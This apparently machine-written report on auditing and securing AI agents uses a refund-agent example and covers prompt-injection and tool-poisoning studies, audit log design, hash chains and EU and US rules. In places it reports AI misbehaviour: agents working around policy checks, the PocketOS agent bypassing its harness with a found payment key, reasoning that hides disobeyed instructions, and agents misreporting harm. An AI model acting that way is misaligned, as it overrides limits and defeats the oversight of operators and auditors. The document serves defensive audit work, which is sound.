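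*MCP-DPT* (2026) lists tools for such checks, including MCP-Scan, which looks for suspicious descriptions and pins approved ones, and several gateways that sit between agents and servers. But *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found in November that none of the frameworks it examined scanned tool descriptions. It recommends storing hashes of the descriptions and alerting users when they change. Legitimate updates also trigger these alerts, and if every employee gets them, many will approve the changes without reading them. One person who knows the tool should therefore review each update for the whole company.

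### How large the risk is now

Current models resist most published injections. Across twelve replications of attacks on commercial products, the five models in the ROGUE-AI tests caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the models must have resisted it in most of those 108.

The replications also lacked some product details that the attacks needed. After Wang and colleagues restored such details and reran eight of the attacks, the older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five, while each of the five main models reproduced zero to four. EchoLeak was one of the attacks they never reproduced. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected request as an attack and refused it.

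Malicious components remain much more effective than untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but in 62% of sessions with a malicious or altered component. Part of this difference comes from the test's scoring, which counted any email the agent sent as harm when the mail server was dishonest. The test also didn't measure how often companies install such components. Still, a company that has chosen a model that resists untrusted instructions should now spend more effort reviewing tools than filtering text.

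Models can't reliably ignore injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type, not an estimate of everyday risk, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But successful attacks on each model kept increasing in proportion to the number of attempts.

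The attacker's persistence and the setting can change the result completely. The figures below for Claude models come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
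| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 5, test by Gray Swan | Not reported | 2.0% after 15 |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had been independent, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that no attack worked in some scenarios, while in others one eventually did. Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in one setting and failed often in another, so a company can't assume that a result for coding applies to an agent that uses a web browser.

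Opus 5 is a clear improvement on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which had an attack success rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But newer models don't always do better. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Attackers also keep learning, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026.

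A support desk is unusually vulnerable to repeated attacks because anyone can open another ticket. If each malicious ticket independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The shop can limit how many tickets each customer can open. It can also count the calls that the harness refuses for each customer and, after a few refusals, pass that customer's tickets to an employee.

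## What a record must contain for an action to be audited

Suppose a customer has bought a kettle for $80 (order 4417) and a toaster for $120 (order 4471), and reports that the kettle arrived broken. The agent proposes a refund for the toaster by mistake. Both orders belong to the customer and qualify for a refund, so the code's checks pass. An employee approves the payment, and the shop pays $40 too much. Three months later, an auditor notices that the refund doesn't match the complaint and finds this line in the debugging log:

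```
10:32:07  run 61f0  issue_refund  ok  412 ms
```

| Auditor's question | What the line shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A refund call succeeded | The order number and the amount |
| In what context? | The run's identifier | The ticket, the order lookup, any failed attempts |
| Was it allowed? | Nothing | The rules in force and the result of the check |
| Who was responsible? | Nothing | The approver and the version of the agent |
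| Can the record be trusted? | Nothing | Any protection against later changes |

The payment provider's records would supply the amount and the card, but not the ticket or the approver. Code written for auditing can omit almost as much. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail" that should include parameters and reasons, but its sample code stores only the time, session, function name and phase, plus details of any error.

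### Five dimensions of auditability

The five questions come from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Each question corresponds to one dimension of auditability.

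*Action recoverability* concerns what happened. It has two measures, because a log can mention every action and still omit the details:

```
coverage = relevant actions in the record / relevant actions that occurred
fidelity = average share of the needed fields kept for each recorded action
```

If the log lists every refund but keeps only two of eight needed fields, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity 25%.

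*Lifecycle coverage* means recording the context of an action, including retries, approvals and handovers. For example, a policy check may block an agent's email, and the agent may then change the text and get a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the normal process or worked around the check. A missing approval is also ambiguous, because either nobody gave it or nobody recorded it. The harness can avoid this by writing "approval not required" when none is needed, instead of leaving the field empty.

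*Policy checkability* means an auditor can tell from the record whether an action followed the rules. *Responsibility attribution* means the action can be traced from the program that carried it out back to the person or organisation that started it. *Evidence integrity* means the record is protected against undetected changes. Without that protection, an auditor can't rely on the other four.

### How one missing field can prevent a verdict

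A rule can have three outcomes: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the question. Take the rule that an employee must approve any refund of $50 or more before payment. Checking it requires the amount, the approver, the time of approval and the time of payment. Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field is enough to make such a rule undecidable:

```
a rule is decidable only if the relevant entries, taken together,
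    contain every field it requires
no entry contains the approver
therefore the approval rule is undecidable
```

Recording more entries in the same format wouldn't help. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and the researchers call it "not a deep result". It is also slightly too strict, because a $10 refund complies with this rule whoever approved it. The missing field does matter for the $120 refund.

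A company can test its log format before anything goes wrong by seeing which of its rules an auditor could verify from the log. Suppose a shop caps refunds at $200, allows one per order, refunds only the original card, accepts claims within 30 days and requires approval for refunds of $50 or more. If the log holds only each refund's order number and amount, an auditor can check the first two of these five rules. Checking the other three requires the card, the dates and the approval.

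The proof covers only rules that code can check. The agent broke the rule that a refund must concern the product in the complaint, and checking that rule requires someone to understand the ticket. The record can preserve the ticket for a person to read.

### How far the evidence supports the argument

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it can be audited. They support this with three sets of results, all from tools they developed.

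One security scanner reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is indirect evidence, because a security hole doesn't show what a project records. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version automatically classified 615 of its 680 initial findings in OpenClaw as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberately broad plug-in permissions, so the false-alarm rate may be lower in other projects, but raw counts from such a scanner need checking.

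The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed record before the call runs. This added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A typical model call takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a support desk making 5,000 calls a week would have about 60 false alarms.

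The third method hides a statistical signal in the text that agents write, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote each passage when the logs are gone. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, but it can't be applied to a payment, which leaves no such text.

The timing result is the most useful of the three because it removes the objection that checking and recording every call would slow an agent down. But the researchers haven't audited a complete system, and they examined no commercial products, so the case for the five dimensions rests mainly on argument. That argument is convincing, partly because the main claim is close to a definition, but it doesn't show how often companies lack the records they need.

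### A sample record for the refund

The format below is based largely on the eight fields that Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose in *Agent Flight Recorder*, with an added field for retries.

```
record:           88213, 2026-09-14 10:32:07 UTC
task:             ticket 2093, "kettle arrived broken"
requester:        customer 5518, through the web form
agent:            refund-agent 3.4, run 61f0
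authority:        token for one refund on order 4471, up to $120
model:            exact version named in the provider's reply
prompt:           version 27, hash 9c1e...
inputs:           ticket text, hash 41ab...; order 4471, hash d07c...
proposed action:  issue_refund(order=4471, amount=120.00)
policy check:     refund rules version 12, all five passed
approver:         employee 112 at 10:31:50; screen shown, hash 77e2...
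executed action:  refund $120.00, order 4471, original card
attempts:         2, same idempotency key; the first timed out
result:           refund rf_5520, confirmed by the payment provider
earlier steps:    88209 (read ticket), 88211 (looked up order)
previous hash:    e5b0...
```

The auditor can tell from this record that the ticket was about a kettle and that the model proposed refunding the wrong order. The refund passed all five rules, but no rule compared the order with the complaint. The harness sent the request twice under one key, and the provider confirmed a single refund.

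The proposed and executed actions have separate fields because the harness might change a call before running it. Here they match, so the mistake came from the proposal. The copy of the approval screen shows whether the employee could have noticed the mistake. If the screen included the complaint and the word "toaster", the employee had enough information to refuse. If it showed only an amount, the shop's design is more to blame. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the exact action, since anyone who can write to the log could fake an approval by typing in an employee's number.

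Version numbers matter because companies often change prompts and models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators have to find out which model and prompt were live, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many companies this information is spread across configuration files, deployment logs and emails. The paper proposes recording approvals and exceptions in the audit trail itself. For the shop, that would include who approved version 12 of the refund rules.

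The harness should write one entry before it sends the payment and another when the result arrives. If it writes only at the end, a crash can leave a payment with no record.

Named fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a query on the relevant field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the failures and queries themselves. They also compared their system with a plain log, and a mature logging product would probably do better than the text search.

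### What tracing standards leave out

Many companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each timed operation as a span. Its conventions for generative AI, including *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, cover some of what the auditor needs.

| Information | Status in the conventions |
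|---|---|
| Tool name and call identifier | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | Off unless the developer opts in |
| Agent's name and version | Required where available |
| Exact model that replied | Recommended |
| Standing instructions and messages | Off unless the developer opts in |
| Policy check and approver | No field |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace of the wrong refund would omit the order number and the amount, much like the debugging log. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out because it is often large and sensitive. For production, it recommends storing the content separately and referencing it in the trace.

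Tracing systems often keep only a sample of runs to save space. A sample is enough to find out why an agent is slow, but it may not include the refund an auditor is asking about.

A developer can add custom fields for the approver and the policy check, but an auditor's queries may then work for one company's agent and fail on another's. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls the lack of a common trace format for agents a central open problem. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions to a separate repository in June and that they were still in development on 21 August, without an official release. The table reflects the version from before the move.

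*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes OpenTelemetry, which standardises how systems pass on measurements, from audit trails, which capture identity, authorisation and delegation. A company can use both if it keeps complete audit records in a separate store and adds the trace identifier to each one, so that engineers can go from the audit record of a disputed refund to the technical details in its trace.

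### Protecting the record from changes

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Storage that only accepts new entries | The entries reveal nothing if someone gets around the storage |
| 2 | A hash chain | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
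| 3 | Digital signatures | Someone with the signing key can forge entries |

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it:

```
hash(i) = H(entry(i), hash(i − 1))
```

H is the same kind of fingerprint function used to detect changed tool descriptions. If someone changes $120 to $80 in entry 500, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored with entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every fingerprint from entry 500 to the end.

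An administrator with full control of the log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves a consistent chain. Deleting the last 20 entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. To guard against both, the company can regularly send the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it, such as an outside auditor's mailbox. If it sends the hash every hour, someone can still alter without detection the entries written since the last one was sent, but not older entries.

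Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final entry, because no entry follows it. Storing a combined fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries made those changes detectable too. But when the researchers created a second, internally consistent version of the log, they could detect it only by comparing it with fingerprints stored outside the log.

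They stored these fingerprints on a public blockchain, which anyone can check without trusting either side. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a secondary network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. Using a public blockchain can make sense when two companies dispute an action and haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. For a shop's internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

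A chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If the refund agent found a payment key and called the provider directly, as the PocketOS agent did with its hosting company, the harness wouldn't record the call. The shop can catch this by comparing the provider's list of refunds with its own records every day, since a refund without an entry must have bypassed the harness. A chain also can't prevent false entries. If an attacker takes over the program that writes the log, any later entry may be false. Signing an old log doesn't prove that nobody changed it before it was signed.

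### Why rerunning the model doesn't reproduce the decision

An auditor can't rely on giving the model the same ticket again in place of much of this record because, as with a task resumed after a crash, the model may answer differently, even at temperature zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first differed at the 103rd token.

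The variation came from the batch-dependent rounding differences mentioned earlier, and *AgentReplay* (2026) explains how their effect grows. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply can change too.

Special software that makes the calculation independent of the batching reduced the 80 texts to one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) presents reproducibility as more achievable, citing work in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings were fixed, and other work with exact repetition on fixed hardware. A company that runs its own model might get exact repetition if it keeps the same hardware and software. A customer of a hosted model usually can't control either, and a 98% match isn't enough when two swapped digits can cause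 the wrong refund.

The auditor therefore needs the saved output, as a resumed task does. Repeated runs from the saved context can still show whether the mistake was systematic or rare, as they did in the ROGUE-AI experiments.

Reruns can also mislead an auditor about which step mattered. Mahale constructs a four-step example in which only a lookup and the payment based on it affect the outcome. If the auditor restarts the run from an irrelevant step before the lookup, the model also repeats the lookup, which may now turn out differently. On average, the outcome changes exactly as much as if the auditor had restarted from the lookup itself, so the irrelevant step appears equally important.

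Keeping the later random choices fixed solves this for the irrelevant steps, whose measured effect falls to exactly zero. But it requires control over how the model picks its tokens, and in about one run in ten the lookup's measured effect was also zero. Mahale tested the method only on this artificial example. These results are a good reason to be cautious about any claim that a tool can find the step that caused a failure.

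### What the model's reasons are worth

If the auditor also asked the agent why it refunded the toaster, the answer would come from a new model call that reads the saved context, much as the auditor does, and has no memory of making the choice. That answer would be an interpretation written afterwards, like the Replit agent's confession, and agents often misreport harm even at the time of the action.

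Reasoning text that the model wrote before the refund is better evidence, but still weak. Researchers often test such text by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives examples from ordinary prompts, with no planted hint, in which the reasoning text leaves out important parts of the decision.

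Plausible reasoning can hide the fact that a model disobeyed an instruction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to sources they were inclined to disagree with. In 65.1% of the reasoning texts from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This looks responsible to someone who reads only the reasoning, who would need the original instruction to see the problem. The paper covers older models, but a company that keeps reasoning text should still keep the instructions with it.

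Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records because it varies between models and versions, it can contain private information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A company that is allowed to keep the reasoning could store it separately, marked as the model's own account. If the reasoning includes "the customer's toaster is broken", the auditor can check that claim against the ticket.

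Stated conclusions can also mislead the auditor. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six agents, introduced a defect at one step, and asked another model to identify that step. When the agents used GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditing model was right in 26.0% of cases when it read their reports and in 63.9% when it read the original documents. When the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, its accuracy was nearly the same with either source (63.2% and 63.3%).

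The reports contained a line naming the suspected origin. Arslan deleted only that line and measured the effect on the GPT-4.1 Mini cases:

| Agents' suspicions | Auditor correct with the line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None named the true origin | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| At least one named it | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Whether the line helps therefore depends on how often the agents are right. Two stronger auditing models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the line when the suspicions were wrong. A company could record observations and conclusions in separate fields and have the auditor examine the observations first.

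### Full records and privacy

A record detailed enough to audit also holds a lot of information about the customer. The ticket may contain a name, an address or a medical reason for the complaint. Because the harness resends the context at every step, careless logging stores these details many times. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between auditing and privacy but don't establish which privacy measures would still leave a record good enough for an audit.

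A record can store only fingerprints (hashes) of the sensitive texts. The safety-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default for every prompt and response, but can optionally store the full text. If the shop later produces the ticket, a matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed it, but the shop can't recover a deleted ticket from its fingerprint. Fingerprints also protect short values poorly. An order number has only a few thousand possible values, so anyone can compute all their fingerprints and find the match unless the shop adds a secret random value before hashing.

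Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full content but encrypt each entry with a different key. The chain holds only fingerprints and basic facts such as the time and the tool. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives the keys to those three and can't read the rest.

Encryption also allows content to be erased without breaking the chain, because destroying the key makes the text unreadable but leaves the fingerprint in place. But in this system, the keys for a batch derive from one batch key, so deleting a single entry's key doesn't erase its content while the batch key exists. A business that expects deletion requests could instead create an independent key for each customer. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law, partly because the unencrypted facts may still identify someone.

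The shop also has to decide which fields to leave readable for routine checks. The order number, amount, dates, card reference, rule version and approver are enough to check all five refund rules, so the ticket's text can stay encrypted until someone disputes a refund. If the shop erases the text before then, an auditor could still confirm that the $120 refund passed every rule, but could no longer find out that the customer had complained about a kettle.

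## What laws, supervisors and auditors ask for

An auditor who finds the record of the mistaken toaster refund needs to judge it against a standard, such as the shop's refund rules or the law. Most of the laws that cover a refund agent are older than agents and apply whether a clerk, a script or a model makes the payment. Several public bodies published guidance specifically on agents in 2026, but it is voluntary.

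### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. For office software, the relevant list of high-risk uses is in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

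The classification depends on the intended use, so the same model and harness can fall into different categories in different departments. An agent that filters job applications is high-risk, while the refund agent probably isn't, because issuing refunds isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

The refund agent could also become high-risk as the shop adds functions. If it starts to offer payment by instalments and assesses each customer's creditworthiness, the list's entry on credit applies. That entry exempts fraud detection, so checking a claim for fraud would not make the agent high-risk. The entry on employment applies if the agent assigns tickets to employees according to their individual behaviour.

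Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never applies to a system that profiles people. An agent that ranks applicants profiles them, so the company can't avoid the duties by having a person make the final choice. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft classification guidelines, which may settle some borderline cases.

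| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | Refund agent | Agent that screens applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, if it communicates with applicants |
| Logging, human oversight and deployers' duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 | Probably not | Yes |

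The date in the last row was originally 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on logging, oversight and deployers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

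The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. That duty falls on the provider. A shop that builds its own refund agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has to include the notice itself.

### What a deployer of a high-risk system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text of the deployers' duties. A company that screens applicants with an agent will have to:

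- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months;
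- tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

An employer that uses such a system on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, must also inform the affected workers and their representatives in advance.

A company that builds the screening agent itself on a vendor's model also takes on the provider's duties. It must design the system to record events automatically and to let the people overseeing it understand its output, override it and stop it.

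Article 26 requires records to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be too short for refund records. If the agent pays a wrong refund in January and the auditors examine that year's accounts the following February, the record must be kept for at least 13 months.

Under the article, banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial services law, and they keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

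### Duties that predate agents

US law requires companies with publicly traded securities to maintain internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation, that the records support correct financial statements, that only authorised people have access to the company's assets, and that somebody regularly compares the records with the assets. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must also assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls.

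If the shop were such a company, several parts of its refund system would already count as controls of this kind. The refund rules set out what management has authorised, the token for one refund limits access to money, and the daily comparison with the payment provider's list can reveal unrecorded payments.

A single $40 overpayment would not matter to the accounts, but the auditor checks whether weak controls could let through errors large enough to mislead investors. If the agent overpaid by $40 on 5% of a thousand tickets a week, the shop would lose $2,000 a week, or $104,000 a year. A large retailer could absorb that sum, but it might have a hundred times as many tickets and lose $10.4 million a year.

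The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. They must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and they remain fully responsible when a supplier does the work. DORA would therefore cover a payment company's refund agent but not the kettle shop's.

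The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only in certain cases, for example with explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Deciding an $80 dispute probably falls below the threshold. Rejecting a job applicant is much more likely to meet it, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

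Applicants therefore have this protection now, a year before the AI Act's hiring rules take effect. The restriction may still apply if an employee approves every rejection, because European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have real influence over the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's ranking of applicants.

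The GDPR also requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so processing data lawfully isn't enough if a company can't show it. France's data protection authority has published a note on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### When one agent requests and approves

Separation of duties means nobody both requests and approves the same transaction. An employee then needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a second person can catch mistakes. Companies usually enforce this through permissions. For example, one employee's login can enter an invoice, and another's can release the payment.

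Giving one agent permission both to change contracts and to approve payments removes the protection of separating those duties. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an invented example. A procurement agent handles approvals and contact with suppliers, and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

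Employees can also use an agent to get around limits on their own permissions. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is. This is another reason to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. An employee who can edit the agent's prompt also shouldn't be able to approve the refunds it proposes, because that person could influence both the proposal and the decision.

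Using two agents is only a partial solution. The agencies suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They would let several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and require a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. How much a second agent helps depends on how often it misses the first one's mistakes:

```
P(wrong refund) = P(wrong proposal) × P(approver misses it, given a wrong proposal)
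```

Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong proposal in 5% of cases. If the approver misses one in ten of these, 0.5% of refunds go wrong. If the approver is a copy of the same model with the same context and misses nine in ten, 4.5% go wrong, which is hardly better than the 5% with no approver.

In the ROGUE-AI experiments, models usually repeated their harmful choices, which gives some reason to fear the worse result. But reviewing a proposal may be easier than making one, so the experiments don't show how often a copy would miss the mistake.

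A model from another vendor would probably share fewer errors with the first. But if both models receive the customer's ticket, a malicious instruction in it could affect both. The shop could give the approving model only the order and the refund rules, but then that model couldn't detect a refund for a toaster when the complaint was about a kettle.

For small refunds, the shop can let code approve what the model proposes. Companies already use similar automatic approvals for routine transactions, where a person approves the rule instead of each payment. Proposal and approval stay separate only if the agent cannot change the rule or call the payment service directly. Larger refunds still need approval from an employee who sees the complaint and has time to read it, because people who handle too many approvals can start signing without checking.

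### When the model or the prompt changes

Change control means that a change reaches production only after somebody has tested it and a person other than its author has approved it. For conventional software, this mostly applies to new code and settings. An agent can also behave differently after an edit to its prompt, a new tool description, a different method of shortening the context or a model update.

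Model updates are the hardest of these to control because another company makes them. Vendors often offer a model under both an exact version name and a general name for whichever version is current. If the shop uses the general name, a model it has never tested may start proposing refunds, with no change request for an auditor to find. Test results from the spring would then provide little evidence of how the system handles refunds in the autumn.

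A workable procedure for the refund agent has five steps:

1. The shop fixes the exact model version and records the version named in each reply.
2. When the vendor announces a replacement, an employee opens a change request.
3. The shop repeats its release tests, including about 300 varied refund cases.
4. A second employee reviews the results and approves the new version for a small share of tickets.
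5. The old version stays available until the live results are in.

The change record could look like this:

```
change:      refund-agent 3.4 → 3.5
what:        new model version; prompt 27 unchanged
reason:      vendor retires the old model on 30 November
tests:       300 refund cases, no wrong payments
requested:   employee 87
approved:    employee 140, after the tests
released:    5% of tickets for two weeks, then all
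fallback:    version 3.4 until 30 November, then employees
```

The six agencies likewise recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to known good behaviour, and permitting only approved versions of tools. But a company can't return to a model that its vendor has switched off. After 30 November, the fallback in this example is for employees to handle the tickets, so the shop has to make sure enough employees can do that.

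If a vendor supplies the whole agent as a service, the shop may not be able to stay on one version. It can ask for a contract that requires advance notice of changes, and it can run a fixed set of test tickets every day. With twenty tickets a day, the shop would soon notice a drastic change, but a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would add only about one failure every five days and could go unnoticed for weeks.

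Some agents also change their own behavior by saving notes for later tasks. A note such as "always refund damaged kitchen goods in full" works like a new refund rule that nobody has approved. The agencies advise companies to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions. A company could similarly restrict saved notes by letting the agent suggest them and having an employee approve them.

A coding agent that writes a change, approves it and puts it into production can violate both change control and separation of duties. After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced peer review, a control that many companies had long applied to human programmers.

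### Guidance written for agents

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The framework's four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and end users' responsibility. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update on 20 May added case studies and covered multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily.

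Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers companies that use agents built by others, so a company can't leave responsibility for a purchased agent entirely to the vendor.

The joint guidance from the six agencies, also voluntary, is more restrictive. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. Organisations that go ahead should give agents little autonomy at first, extend it as the results justify, and reduce it after failures.

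A strict reading of this advice might rule out the refund agent, which handles personal data and pays out money. One of the agencies' scenarios involves a support agent that triages tickets. In it, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

But the same document also explains how people should approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. It sets no threshold by amount of money or kind of data. A shop could reasonably treat a capped refund to the original card as low-risk, but doing the same for a refund of any size to any account would be hard to defend. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

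The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several documents, but none yet gives companies a finished set of controls for agents. The agent identity project at its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, mainly adapts existing identity standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a related series of posts in October.

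NIST also maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. NIST plans "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, offered an outline for predictive AI but listed no draft for agents. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The January outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), places the volume on agents last and gives 2027 as the planned completion date for the series.

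ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers controls and a checklist in *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026).

### From requirement to evidence

Auditors usually examine whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout the audit period. A written policy can support only the first. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, the decisions they may take, what triggers a review and how issues are escalated. It would also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

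The table below applies the same approach to the other requirements. The evidence column contains suggestions, since the rules themselves rarely prescribe a format.

| Requirement | Source and status | Part of the system | Evidence an auditor could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorised refunds go out | US internal control rules, binding on public companies | Refund rules in code, token for one refund | A sample of refund records with the rule version, check results and approver |
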